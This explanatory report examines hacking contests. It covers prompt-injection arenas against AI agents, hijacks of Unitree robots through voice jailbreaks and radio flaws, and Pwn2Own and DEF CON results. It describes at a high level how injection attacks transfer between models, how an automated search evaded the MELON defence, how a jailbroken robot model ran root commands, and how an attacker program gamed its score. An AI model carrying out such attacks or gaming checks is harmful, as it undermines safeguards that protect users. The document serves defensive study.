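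Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed their contestants' emails on models that were not in the contest. The emails succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 32% of the time on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. They also tried the attacks, without adapting them, in a simple coding agent with different instructions, and 37% still worked on GPT-4o.

This means an attacker who spends an afternoon on one product may find attacks that work on several. It also makes competitions more useful to companies whose models were not included, if those companies can get the attacks. Gray Swan published only some of the Arena's attacks on open models, gave each participating developer the data on its own model, and shared the full set with the British and American government institutes.

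### The October 2026 relaunch

Gray Swan has repeated the Arena several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in every quarter from late 2025, the latest in August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios as well as new models for each round, so a lower success rate in a later round would not by itself show that models had improved.

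On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its platform with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the prizes total $300,000, and Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection sponsor the contest. The organisers planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. The article was published on launch day, so it describes the contest's design but not its results.

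The Beam report says that contestants now attack production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in a real product. Kahn reports that every model on the public platform now has its guardrails on, whereas the organisers of the earlier Arena had asked for filters to be off. The new results should therefore be closer to what a customer would experience, although the surroundings are still simulated. They are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a lower rate of successful attacks could come from the filters or the harness rather than the model.

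The Beam report calls the contest "the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date". The sponsor is describing its own event, but the claim about realism is plausible, given how artificial the earlier set-ups were. Gray Swan deliberately keeps some of that artificiality. It checks whether anyone can escape from the simulated environments, requires a human to drive each agent, and bars contestants who ignore an agent that has started to misbehave.

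The contestants have changed as well. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the first competition, in September 2024, contestants broke some open Chinese models within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic usually took them many hours but still no more than about a day. The best attacker on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Setting up an attack on an agent now takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. If success rates fall over the next few years, better models and a smaller supply of good attackers could each be part of the explanation.

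### Human contestants and automated attackers

If skilled attackers are becoming scarce, software might be able to replace them. Nasr and colleagues made the most direct comparison between the two. They attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Their methods included a human competition and an automated search. In the search, one language model proposed attacks, another scored the results, and the program kept the most promising attacks and generated variations on them.

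Human contestants and the search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 20 (69%), using up to 800 queries per combination.

But this compares hundreds of people with one run of an automated search, and the search's results varied so much that several runs might have done considerably better. The best of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. An average contestant would also have done worse. The humans did better as a group because there were many different people, a few of them very good.

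The search had two advantages over a crowd. It put the same maximum effort into each scenario, whereas people spent more time on some than on others. It could also test far more cases, using a set of 80 samples where the competition used a single pair of tasks for each defence.

The automated search could also adapt to a specific defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and flags an attack if the agent takes the same action in both runs. When MELON protected Llama 3.3, the search got past it on 76% of tasks without any information about how it worked. After the researchers added a description of the defence, the search quickly found attacks that behaved differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%. Contestants got past MELON too, but the search did so without a person having to work out how.

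Automated attackers can also get high scores in ways that reveal little about the defence. Another of Nasr and colleagues' programs learned to get a high score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo the text they have just been given. The researchers checked all of their reported attacks by hand, which is practical for a study of 12 defences but would be much harder for 1.8 million attempts.

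Humans and software can also work together. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort their contestants' successful attacks into 12 general techniques and write 500 new attacks based on them. With no feedback and no second tries, 90 of these worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. These rates are low, but the software needed no further human ideas and could have produced many more attacks.

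The balance has probably shifted since Nasr and colleagues published their comparison in October 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models, partly because existing red-teaming methods could not keep up. OpenAI also says its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so the tests no longer distinguish between good models. Human competitions are still a useful check on such tests. At most 0.2% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5 on the standard tests for agents, but when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed their contestants' emails on it, 22.8% of them succeeded.

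## What have robot and vehicle hacking contests shown?

Nobody could get hurt in the prize competitions, because the agents worked with simulated inboxes, files and medical records, but a hacked robot or car can injure people. Two hackers in Shanghai demonstrated this in 2025 by taking over a humanoid robot and having it knock down a mannequin. Several other research teams have found flaws in the same company's robots, so there is little reason to doubt that the attack worked. It is much harder to estimate how much danger the attack implies for the public, and the same is true of the better-documented contests on cars.

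### The demonstration in Shanghai

At GEEKCon, a hacking competition that began in 2014, Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of the security company DARKNAVY targeted a Unitree Robotics humanoid that sells for about 100,000 yuan ($14,200). According to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), they spoke to the robot, which was online, and took full control of it through a flaw in its built-in AI agent. They then used it to attack a second robot over short-range wireless, and controlled that one in less than three minutes even though it had no internet connection. Finally, on their command, one of the hacked robots walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground.

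Aruco, a French-language site, describes the same sequence. Neither account gives the robots' software version or explains how the second robot was set up, so "offline" may mean only that it had no internet connection, with its Bluetooth radio still on. The demonstration showed that disconnecting a robot from the internet doesn't isolate it, which many owners may not realise, but it didn't show that anyone can attack a robot whose radios are off.

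Accounts of the event itself describe two robots, but some retellings went much further. Fanatical Futurist opens by warning that one whispered word could let foreign spies control "an army of robots". *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), an article by the investment firm Activant Capital, reports that the exploit spread to other robots nearby and created a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one attacker's control. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* extends the attacks to robots "not actively in use", which may be a misreading of "offline".

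An army would require each infected robot to find and infect others without help. Suppose an infected robot comes within range of *k* vulnerable robots before somebody notices, and infects each with probability *q*. The infection keeps growing only if *k* × *q* is greater than one. For the only robot in a house, *k* is close to zero. It could be far higher at an event like the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, where teams brought 2,056 robots in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). In Shanghai, the attack spread from one robot to just one other, with the researchers present.

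### Model, radio or ordinary software?

The voice attack combined a weakness in the model with a mistake in the software around it. heise online's *39C3* reports that Unitree's G1 humanoid uses ChatGPT's language model to turn speech into actions. With the right sentences, the researchers got the model to run system commands with root privileges, which give complete control of the operating system. This is closer to a jailbreak than to a hidden-instruction attack because the attacker talks to the model directly, although the victim is the robot's owner. A better-trained model might have refused. The attack also worked only because programmers had let the model run such commands, and they could remove that access without retraining the model.

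The wireless step is harder to classify. According to Fanatical Futurist, the first robot infected the second over NFC, the technology in contactless bank cards, which works over a few centimetres. The mention of NFC is probably a translation error. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao at a hacker congress in Hamburg in December 2025, listed Bluetooth, local Wi-Fi and a radio standard called LoRa as ways in, but not NFC. The LoRa link, which connects the robot to its handheld controller, had no encryption and very weak authentication, so the flaw was in the wireless link itself. The known Bluetooth flaw is an ordinary software mistake, in which the robot fails to check data it receives during Wi-Fi setup.

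Either could perhaps have carried the attack to the second robot. If the researchers used that Bluetooth flaw, others had probably already published it, and Pwn2Own would have recorded a collision.

Making the robot punch required no further access once an attacker had control of it. Xiao explains in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) that an attacker first takes control remotely, then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. But the punch did take preparation. For a similar demonstration at the Hamburg talk, the team spent two weeks reverse-engineering the robot's protected control software before it could add punches, according to heise online. A less skilled attacker might get into the robot but be unable to make it fight, at least until an expert shared the method.

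The most worrying flaw Qu and colleagues found was in Unitree's cloud management service, and it was not part of the reported stage show. They combined it with the attack on the AI agent to take over any G1 connected to the internet. An attacker could do this from another country, without needing robots to infect one another. Any case for worrying about robot armies rests mainly on this finding.

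### Do other researchers find the same problems?

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published the Bluetooth flaw on 20 September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that it affects two robot dogs, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. These models share firmware derived from one codebase, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the official US record of the flaw. Findings about Unitree's dogs are therefore often relevant to its humanoids.

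Makris and Finisterre consider the flaw "wormable", meaning that infected robots could spread the attack by themselves. However, GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists a proof of concept but rates the flaw as not "automatable", meaning that attackers can't reliably automate its exploitation. If the Shanghai demonstration used this flaw, it is some evidence against that rating, but one infection doesn't prove that the flaw is wormable. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, sensibly says only that the attack "could potentially become wormable".

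In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported ten flaws in a Go2 robot, only one of them in the AI model. The robot's chat system rejected inappropriate requests in English but answered equivalent ones in Chinese with insults and unsafe role play. Huang and colleagues argue that this flaw could also lead to dangerous movements, but they demonstrated it only in what the robot said. The other nine flaws were far more useful to attackers. They included poor encryption, a phone app that accepted forged commands, and a cloud service that let attackers claim somebody else's robot.

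The team set out to study the parts of robots that jailbreak research ignores, so its finding that one flaw in ten lay in the model doesn't show how often robot flaws occur there. Makris had published the robots' fixed encryption keys in July, five months earlier, so the paper is wrong to call all ten flaws "previously undocumented". This overlap helps in judging whether the Shanghai result holds off stage, because two groups found the same weakness.

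*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), an assessment of the G1 by the company Alias Robotics, found layered defences but concluded that the robot was vulnerable to traditional and robot-specific attacks. Makris had also found a backdoor in the Go1, an older robot dog. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that the backdoor allowed anyone to spy on customers around the world. These groups are not wholly independent, since Makris and Finisterre have written a paper with the founder of Alias Robotics. Even so, there is strong evidence that Unitree's robots had serious security problems in 2025.

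Unitree's response was slow and then partial. Makris and Finisterre contacted the company in May 2025, but it stopped replying in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. It also set up a security department in the second half of 2025. Qiao found that its competitors Deep Robotics and EngineAI had not done so. But Unitree told the Hamburg researchers that it could fix the LoRa vulnerability only in its next generation of hardware.

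There is less evidence about other makers. Xiao told Qiao that his team took control of a Deep Robotics robot dog in an hour. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. An expensive robot may have no published flaws because fewer people have tried to hack it.

Some robot security events don't involve a contest. Alias Robotics' *CS4R Part 3* describes a half-day workshop for 20 to 40 people in Seoul in October 2025, with live demonstrations of attacks. A live demonstration can prove that a flaw exists, but the presenters choose the robot and the attack, so it doesn't show how competing teams would have fared against a product they had not picked.

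### Pwn2Own Automotive

Pwn2Own Automotive, a car-hacking contest first held in 2024, has published rules, fixed target lists and results for each entry. For the January 2026 event in Tokyo, Zero Day Initiative listed Tesla computers, three dashboard units from other companies, nine charger models, a tool for testing chargers, and three operating systems. The Tesla targets were "bench top" units, meaning the car's electronics set up on a table.

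The prizes reflect how much takeovers can differ. Running code on Tesla's infotainment system was worth $25,000 to $150,000, depending on the route and the level of control. Controlling the chassis network, which links parts such as the brakes and steering, was worth $300,000, and a full remote takeover of the Autopilot computer was worth up to $500,000. A robot contest could show clearly how far an attacker had got by offering separate prizes for the microphone, the camera and the motors.

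Briefly's *Automotive systems get pwned at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* reports that the French team Synacktiv fully took over a Tesla infotainment system by exploiting two flaws. Nobody won the chassis prize. It carried 30 points, and the overall winner, Fuzzware.io, finished with 28, according to Childs (2026) in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*. The unclaimed prize is weak evidence that the brakes are safe, because there may have been no entries for it.

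The number of flaws found at the contest has grown, but the amount paid per flaw has not. *Announcing Pwn2Own Automotive for 2025* (Childs, 2024) provides the 2024 figures in the table, and Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 Day Three and Final Results* provides the 2025 figures.

| Year | Zero-days | Total prizes | Prize money per zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 49 | $1,323,750 | About $27,000 |
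| 2025 | 49 | $886,250 | About $18,100 |
| 2026 | 76 | $1,047,000 | About $13,800 |

The 2026 results are weak evidence that cars became much easier to hack, because many of the targets were chargers and dashboard units, and several teams broke the same ones. On the last day, four teams took over the Alpine dashboard unit, three of them with at least one new flaw. Two of the four earned $5,000 for a target with a listed first prize of $20,000. Repeat wins like these increase the number of flaws found but add little to the prize money or the number of products broken.

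The organiser also excluded relay attacks, in which a thief extends the signal of a wireless car key to unlock the car, so a car could do well at the Tokyo contest and still be easy to steal this way.

### Real products and puzzles

The Car Hacking Village contest at DEF CON is a "capture the flag" competition, in which teams earn points for solving challenges set by the organisers. Walford (2026), in *AUTOCRYPT Wins 1st Place DEF CON 34 Car Hacking*, describes challenges built around vehicle computers, controller boards and complete vehicle systems. In August 2026 the South Korean company Autocrypt won against a field of 83 teams. By its own account, it was the first team to complete every challenge and needed 25 of the 50 hours available.

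The organisers build the challenges, so they know that each has a solution, whereas nobody knows beforehand whether a real product has a flaw that a team can find in time. A team that solves every challenge has shown skill, but it hasn't found anything the organisers didn't know about. The challenges may closely resemble real flaws, but somebody would have to check separately whether cars on the road have the same weaknesses.

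At Pwn2Own in January, Autocrypt's team took over the Alpine unit with two flaws, one of them already known, and earned $3,000. The team also attacked a Grizzl-E home charger but could not demonstrate its exploit in the time allowed, according to Briefly's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*. A team called PetoWorks broke the same charger the next day with a single new flaw, so Autocrypt's failed attempt did not mean the charger was secure.

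Small accidents can decide such attempts. Bieri (2026) explains in *Pwn2Own Tokyo 2026* that his team failed against an Alpine unit in 2025 because the contest's network address was longer than the one they had practised with, which made their attack code one byte too long. Teams at Pwn2Own have only half an hour, so they have much less time to notice this kind of mistake than teams in a 50-hour puzzle contest.

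Autocrypt attributes its DEF CON win partly to AI agents that searched for flaws while its staff decided which ones to pursue. That may well be true, but the win can't show how much the agents helped, because the company did not run a second team without them. Autocrypt also plans to sell the same method to customers, which gives it a reason to credit the agents.

### From a stage to an injury

Robots can hurt people even when nobody has hacked them. Xu told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured someone's foot at his company, and mentioned a robot dog that slammed into children at a Beijing robot conference in August 2025. A hijacked robot could plausibly do the same or worse. How often this would happen depends on how many robots an attacker can reach, how many of them have a person nearby, and whether anything stops them in time.

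Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker reaches 10,000 robots over the internet, that 1% of them have somebody within arm's length, and that emergency stops or quick reactions prevent half the blows. Fifty people would be hit. If only 0.1% of the robots had somebody that close, five people would be hit. The Shanghai demonstration doesn't help estimate any of these quantities, because the researchers put the mannequin there to be hit and had no reason to let anything stop the robot.

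Someone who has to stand close enough to talk to a robot could usually hurt a bystander more easily without the robot. The voice attack makes more sense for someone who wants to plant spying software or cause an injury that looks like a malfunction. The cloud attack is more dangerous because it works remotely, although remote attackers may not know who is in the room unless they can see through the robot's camera.

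Fail-safes are the least documented part of these contests. Qu took about a minute to take over a Unitree humanoid in front of Qiao. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. An operator with only that controller couldn't have stopped it. A separate switch that cuts power to the motors, or a fence, might still have worked. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech university institute CIIRC, recommends treating humanoids like industrial control equipment, with their own isolated part of the network. This would help against an attack over the internet, but by itself it wouldn't stop one over Bluetooth.

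The number of robots in use is also uncertain. heise online gives the researchers' figure of more than 50,000 G1s sold, which seems too high for one humanoid model in 2025 and may include Unitree's robot dogs. Where the robots work matters as much as how many there are. Fanatical Futurist lists entertainment, receptions, hotels, research and teaching as their main uses in 2025, but police in Nottinghamshire, England, were already testing a Go2, and Qu worries about robots in elderly care. The same flaw could do far more harm in a care home than in a laboratory, even though the contest result would be the same.

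The four flaws that let attackers into Unitree's robots also differ in how hard they are to fix. Unitree told the researchers what fixing the LoRa flaw would require, and the other fixes in the table are inferred from where each flaw is.

| Way in | Where the attacker has to be | What a repair requires |
|---|---|---|
| Voice command to the AI agent | Within earshot | Probably a software update |
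| Bluetooth set-up | Within Bluetooth range | An update on every robot |
| LoRa controller link | Within radio range | New hardware |
| Cloud management service | Anywhere | Probably a change to Unitree's servers |

The cloud flaw exposed the most robots, but Unitree could probably repair it for all of them at once. The LoRa flaw requires an attacker nearby, but robots already sold will have it for as long as they are in use. A software update is a partial fix, since it protects only the robots that receive it. If 80% of 50,000 robots get the update, 10,000 remain open to attack, and these may well be the ones their owners monitor least.

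Sometimes there is no update to install. Bieri found that Alpine had not fixed any of the flaws from earlier Pwn2Own contests that let attackers run code on its dashboard units. His team used its exploit from the year before to get into the newer version quickly, which gave them a head start on finding the new flaw the contest required. The count of 76 zero-days in Tokyo therefore excludes old flaws that still worked.

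## Who takes part, and how do prizes and rules shape what is found?

Pwn2Own's rule against known flaws kept Alpine's old ones out of the Tokyo count. Other choices also narrow what a contest can find. The organiser limits who may enter, contestants choose which products to attack and which of their findings to bring, and the organiser decides which of those findings to count. The 2026 contests in Berlin and Ireland show how much these choices matter, partly because the Zero Day Initiative changed its entry rules between them.

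### Getting a place

The Zero Day Initiative described the Berlin contest as "open to all", apart from minors, residents of countries under US embargo, and employees of Trend Micro or Amazon Web Services. But it had more applicants than places. According to Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026), close to 100 entries arrived in the 72 hours before registration closed. Each entry needs a live slot and staff to check it, so the organiser turned away researchers with working exploits for the first time in the contest's 19 years.

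Childs told the site that the organiser had misjudged the rate of late entries. But lateness can't explain every refusal, because Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) mentions a researcher who had spent three weeks trying to sign up. Trend Micro says it "had to be selective about whom to admit" but doesn't say how it chose. If it took the strongest entries, the success rate on stage was higher than the whole field would have achieved, whereas accepting the earliest may have missed the flaws that took longest to find.

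Some of the refused researchers reported their flaws directly to the makers and others began to publish their exploits, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). Hackread calls this a wave of "revenge disclosure", which seems too strong for the best-documented case, that of ggwhyp, a researcher with an exploit chain for Firefox on Windows. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, confirmed to Security Point Break that ggwhyp had reported the flaws responsibly and that it had fixed them that week. As far as Mozilla knew, only demonstration videos of the exploit were public.

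Childs confirmed that Mozilla's fix also knocked out other Firefox entries from people who did have a place, presumably because those entries relied on the same flaw. This was good for Firefox users, but it meant that Firefox faced fewer working attacks on stage than it would have a week earlier.

Refusing an entrant can also make a product look more secure than it is. The only attempt to hack Oracle's AI database in Berlin failed, but Hackread reports that FuzzingLabs, a company that was refused a slot, had a way to break into it. If that attack worked, Oracle's good result depended on who got the slot.

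Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, announced that contestants must already have earned at least $15,000 in total from the Zero Day Initiative, though the organiser could admit up to ten newcomers at its discretion. The organiser would close registration at 80 entries and limited each contestant to five. The event drew "more than 60 entries", according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026), so the 80-entry cap probably turned nobody away. The $15,000 requirement may have deterred people from applying.

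That requirement is a reasonable way to reduce poor entries, but it measures past dealings with one buyer rather than skill. Someone who has always reported flaws directly to the products' makers would not meet it. Ikotas Labs, the Japanese company that won in Ireland, was founded only in 2025. Childs recorded that it earned $20,000 for a single exploit on the first day in Berlin, which was enough to qualify. If the Irish rule had applied in Berlin, the company might have needed one of the ten newcomer places.

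### Withdrawals

Trend Micro reports that more contestants withdrew in Berlin than it had expected, but declines to speculate why. Under the rules of both contests, anyone who withdraws after the start loses half the points at stake. For Codex or Claude Code, the penalty is two points and no money, so a contestant who doesn't care about the overall title has little reason to stay.

A contestant might withdraw because the maker has just fixed the flaw, because the exploit has stopped working for some other reason, or because somebody has offered more for it. The first would be good for the product's users and the last would be bad for them, so a withdrawal shouldn't count for or against the product. In Berlin, each withdrawal also used up a place that could have gone to a researcher who had been turned away.

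### Are cheap targets weak ones?

The Zero Day Initiative set these first prizes for some of its 2026 targets.

| Target | Contest | First prize |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 or iPhone 17, attacked remotely | Ireland | $300,000 |
| WhatsApp, with no action by the victim | Ireland | $300,000 |
| Microsoft Hyper-V | Berlin | $250,000 |
| Microsoft Exchange | Berlin | $200,000 |
| Chrome or Edge, with a sandbox escape | Berlin | $175,000 |
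| Samsung Galaxy S26, attacked remotely | Ireland | $50,000 |
| Claude Code or Codex | Both | $40,000 |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | Both | $40,000 |
| Cursor | Berlin | $30,000 |
| Chroma | Both | $20,000 |

Hyper-V runs several virtual computers on one physical machine. The prize for breaking out of a virtual computer into the machine underneath was about six times the prize for an attack on Codex. Trend Micro says that it reserved the biggest prizes for high-impact flaws in operating systems, browsers and programs like Hyper-V, so a prize reflects how much damage an attack could do as well as how difficult it is. Prizes presumably also depend on how much money the organiser and its sponsors have. The difference in prizes therefore doesn't show that Codex is about six times easier to break.

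The AI prizes are also too uniform to measure difficulty. Ikotas Labs needed seven flaws to break Oracle's database in Ireland and one to break Codex, but the first prize for each was $40,000.

The prize for hacking WhatsApp fell from $1 million in 2025 to $300,000 in 2026, although nobody had broken it at the contest. In 2025 a contestant withdrew an attack that could have won the $1 million, and SecurityWeek reported that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, received only low-risk flaws afterwards. Childs wrote that the contest had come close to a working exploit. The lower prize is weak evidence that WhatsApp had become less secure.

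Prizes for similar products are a better guide. The Irish rules allowed the same remote attacks on the Samsung phone as on the Pixel, for a sixth of the prize. On the first day, three teams were due to attack the Samsung and one the Pixel, which suggests that contestants also thought the Samsung was easier. But Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* that attacks on the Pixel earned nearly half of the prize money in Ireland.

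The prize at which somebody breaks a product is more informative than the prize on offer. Suppose a team values its time at $100 an hour and thinks it has a 50% chance of being paid, allowing for refusals, collisions and last-minute updates. It would break even after 200 hours on a coding agent with a $40,000 prize, or 1,250 hours on Hyper-V with a $250,000 prize. A win against the coding agent then suggests that a few weeks of skilled work were enough. This is only a rough upper limit on the cost, because some teams will work at a loss for the publicity.

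Nobody won the Hyper-V prize, and SecurityWeek's list of eight failed attempts doesn't include one against Hyper-V, so probably nobody tried it on stage. The contest results therefore don't confirm that Hyper-V is harder to break than a coding agent, although it probably is.

Private buyers offer much more for some exploits. In 2024 Crowdfense, a broker that supplies governments, publicly offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit, about 20 times the Pwn2Own Ireland prize. An advertised price isn't a completed sale, and a broker wants an exploit that is reliable and stays secret, whereas Pwn2Own tells the maker about the flaw. Still, someone with an iPhone exploit that meets a broker's standards gives up a lot of money by entering it in the contest, so the contest will tend to attract people who want the flaw fixed, want the publicity or refuse to sell to brokers. Brokers' price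 lists have concentrated on phones, browsers and messaging apps, so they don't help much in estimating the price of an exploit for a coding agent.

### How the winning team chose its targets

Satoki Tsuji, who leads Ikotas Labs, told エンジニアtype, a Japanese magazine for engineers, that his team looked for products other teams were likely to avoid (*AIが見つけた脆弱性を人間が「攻撃」に変える。Pwn2Own世界一のハッカーに聞く、日本勢初優勝の舞台裏*, 2026). He said harder products attract fewer contestants, which lowers the risk that another team will bring the same attack. The team also considered its own interests and what was in the news, which is partly why it chose Codex.

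The payment rules encourage teams to choose products that few others will attack. In Berlin, a first win against Codex paid $40,000, a later win $20,000 and a collision $10,000. Four teams with different working exploits would earn $25,000 each on average, while a team with no rivals would earn $40,000. The number of entries against a product is therefore a poor measure of the scrutiny it received, since a single entry may have come from the best team at the contest.

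Tsuji's five-person team started three to four months ahead and prepared attacks on five products, including the Pixel, a Samsung phone and a Brother printer. Even working full-time for four months, they would have averaged four person-months per product. They broke four of the five. The printer attack failed because the version in Ireland was newer than the one they had tested in Japan, and the maker had removed the function the attack relied on. Removing that function stopped an attack by a very capable team, though the new version may still have other flaws.

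Contestants also don't submit many of the flaws they find. Each entry needs only one working attack, and contestants have to hand over only the flaws they use. Teams that attacked Megatron Bridge told Trend Micro that they had found many exploits for it. Hackread reports that xchglabs, a group that was refused entry, had 86 flaws ready, nearly twice as many as the organiser counted in the whole Berlin contest. Nobody seems to have checked that figure, and some of the 86 may not have been new or serious. Even so, the contest's total is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how many flaws skilled people had found.

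### What contestants used AI for

Every contestant Trend Micro's author asked in Berlin had used a language model at some point. The article's summary extends this to every team, though he took part in only some of the disclosures. Nearly everyone used a model to write the required white paper, and teams that didn't speak English found it useful for translation. Many used coding agents to look for flaws, and everyone reported a high rate of false alarms. Nobody he spoke to said they had used Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model.

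He thinks the main advantage is speed. When he tried coding agents himself, he found their methods surprisingly basic, mostly plain text searching, but they could read far more code than he could in the same time. He got very close to working exploits before the agent flagged the conversation as a possible policy violation. If most contestants search this way, they will probably find more flaws in products whose source code is public, whether or not those products are less secure.

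Tsuji describes a similar division of labour. His team used to combine about two flaws in an attack, because finding more was too difficult. AI now finds many candidate flaws, which made the seven-flaw attack on Oracle possible. Four of the flaws let the team log in as an administrator, and the other three took it from the database to the server underneath. People still had to connect the flaws. For example, one flaw may let an attacker log in as a user who lacks the permissions the next flaw requires. The team got around such problems partly by looking at side effects, such as a file the system left behind after a failed login.

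AI may also make contestants' findings more alike. Tsuji says that hackers who use the same model now find broadly similar flaws, and that teams differ in how well they judge which flaws are real and combine them. He adds that some teams in Ireland failed because flaws they had found with AI did not work on the actual products. So an entry may fail because of a model's mistake that nobody caught in time, rather than because of a strong defence.

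The organiser has also had to use AI. Childs told Security Point Break that submissions to the Zero Day Initiative had risen by 450% in a year and that AI agents now filter out the poor ones, so an analyst looks at "20 cases instead of 1,000". The number of good exploits has therefore probably risen by much less than 450%.

### From 47 flaws to 98

The Berlin and Ireland contests had mostly different targets, so the rise from 47 zero-days in Berlin to 98 in Ireland five months later doesn't show that products became twice as vulnerable. Comparing each contest with its previous edition is fairer. Berlin's total rose from 28 to 47, according to Childs, and Ireland's rose from 73 (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*) to 98. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because targets also change between editions. Before the 2026 event in Ireland, for example, the organiser removed most consumer devices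 and added AI products.

Better search methods could explain the increases even if the products had improved. Suppose a group of products has 200 flaws and contestants find 10% of them, or 20. A year later the makers have reduced the number of flaws to 150, but contestants with better tools find 20% of those, or 30. The count has risen by half even though the products are safer. Researchers could separate the two effects by running the new tools on last year's versions and seeing how many more flaws they find.

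The total also counts flaws rather than broken products. An attack that chains seven flaws together can add seven to the total, whereas the two-flaw attacks that Tsuji's team used to make could add only two. If AI helps contestants build longer chains, the total will rise even if they break the same products as before.

None of this shows that products are getting better, because the contest totals would rise whether or not they were. AI also helps people write software faster, and Trend Micro warns that unrelated projects may now share similar AI-written code and therefore similar flaws.

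### What the organisers and sponsors gain

Trend Micro sells security products, and the contest helps that business. While a maker works on a fix, Trend Micro builds ways to detect and block the attack for its own customers. Gibson reports the company's claim that these customers get protection an average of 115 days before the rest of the industry, though that figure seems to cover all the flaws it handles, not just those from contests. The company also says that makers increasingly neglect to fix reported flaws. That may be true, but slow repairs make its protection more valuable, so an independent figure would be better.

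Makers sometimes help pay for attacks on their own products. Childs thanked Meta as a partner of the 2025 Pwn2Own contest in Ireland, and the storage makers Synology and QNAP as co-sponsors. The targets that year included messaging apps, network storage, and Meta's headsets and smart glasses, according to *Summoning Team won Master of Pwn as Pwn2Own Ireland Rewards $1,024,750* (Paganini, 2025). The prize competitions for AI models have a similar arrangement. Gray Swan, which sells AI security services, takes sponsorship from developers whose models its contestants have attacked.

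A sponsor could press for rules that leave out its product's worst weaknesses, although there is no evidence that any of these companies did so. Sponsorship is at least as likely to make a product look worse. A maker that helps fund large prizes will attract better hackers and more reports of flaws, while a competitor that stays away may get no attention. Buyers who simply counted flaws would then penalise the company that invited the scrutiny.

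The organiser's main safeguard is coordinated disclosure, which allows 90 days for repairs. The organiser also bars its own employees and members of their households from competing, draws the order of attempts at random and publishes the rules in advance. These measures protect users and make it harder to rig an individual result. They do much less to limit the organiser's power to choose targets, set prizes and decide what counts as a win. Contestants can't appeal to independent experts, whereas participants in the 2024 DEF CON challenge could. Trend Micro, a large security company, put none of its own security products on either 2026 target list. It could hardly have judged them fairly, but as a result they went untested at its own contest.

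## If nobody breaks a system, is it secure?

Nobody broke Oracle's AI database at the Berlin contest in May 2026, but only one contestant, Park Jae Min, tried. Childs recorded that the exploit did not work in the time allowed. In October, two teams broke the database in Ireland, VinSOC with five chained flaws and Ikotas Labs with seven.

Many of the flaws used against the database in October were probably already there in May. FuzzingLabs, the company that the organiser had no room for in Berlin, reportedly had a way in at the time. Updates may have added some flaws in between, since fixes can introduce new ones and Antipov (2026), in *Pwn2Own за один день взломал Galaxy S26, Codex, Oracle AI Database*, mentions dozens of fixes to Oracle's database products that summer. But it would be surprising if a few months of updates had created enough flaws for chains of five and seven.

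Other products that survived one attempt were soon broken. The news site Security Boulevard counted eight failed attempts in Berlin. At least four were against products that another team broke at that contest or the next: Oracle's database, Codex, Nvidia's Container Toolkit and Microsoft's SharePoint. According to Security Affairs, Stephen Fewer of Rapid7 failed to break SharePoint on the second day, and another team broke it on the third by chaining two flaws. In Ireland, White Noise Club failed to break the Google Pixel 10 on the first day, and Ikotas Labs won $300,000 for breaking it two days later.

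### What a failed attempt can mean

The Zero Day Initiative said Ikotas Labs "could not get their exploit" working on a Brother printer within the time allotted, almost the same words it used for the failed attack on Oracle's database. The attack failed because the printer in Cork ran a newer version, which lacked a function the attack needed. The team's leader, Satoki Tsuji, told エンジニアtype that the team had worked this out by the second of its three attempts and knew it could not win.

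So the printer did not detect or block anything. The update had removed one way in, which protects owners who install it, but anyone still using the older version is presumably open to the attack. They would be wrong to take the contest result as a sign that their printer was safe.

Ikotas Labs' attack on Codex nearly failed too. OpenAI updated Codex just before the contest, but the team still got its attack working and, according to the magazine, was the only one to break Codex in Ireland. If the team had run out of time to adapt, Codex would have finished the contest unbroken despite having an exploitable flaw.

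An attempt can fail for several other reasons, and they have different implications for the product's users.

| Why the attempt failed | What it implies |
|---|---|
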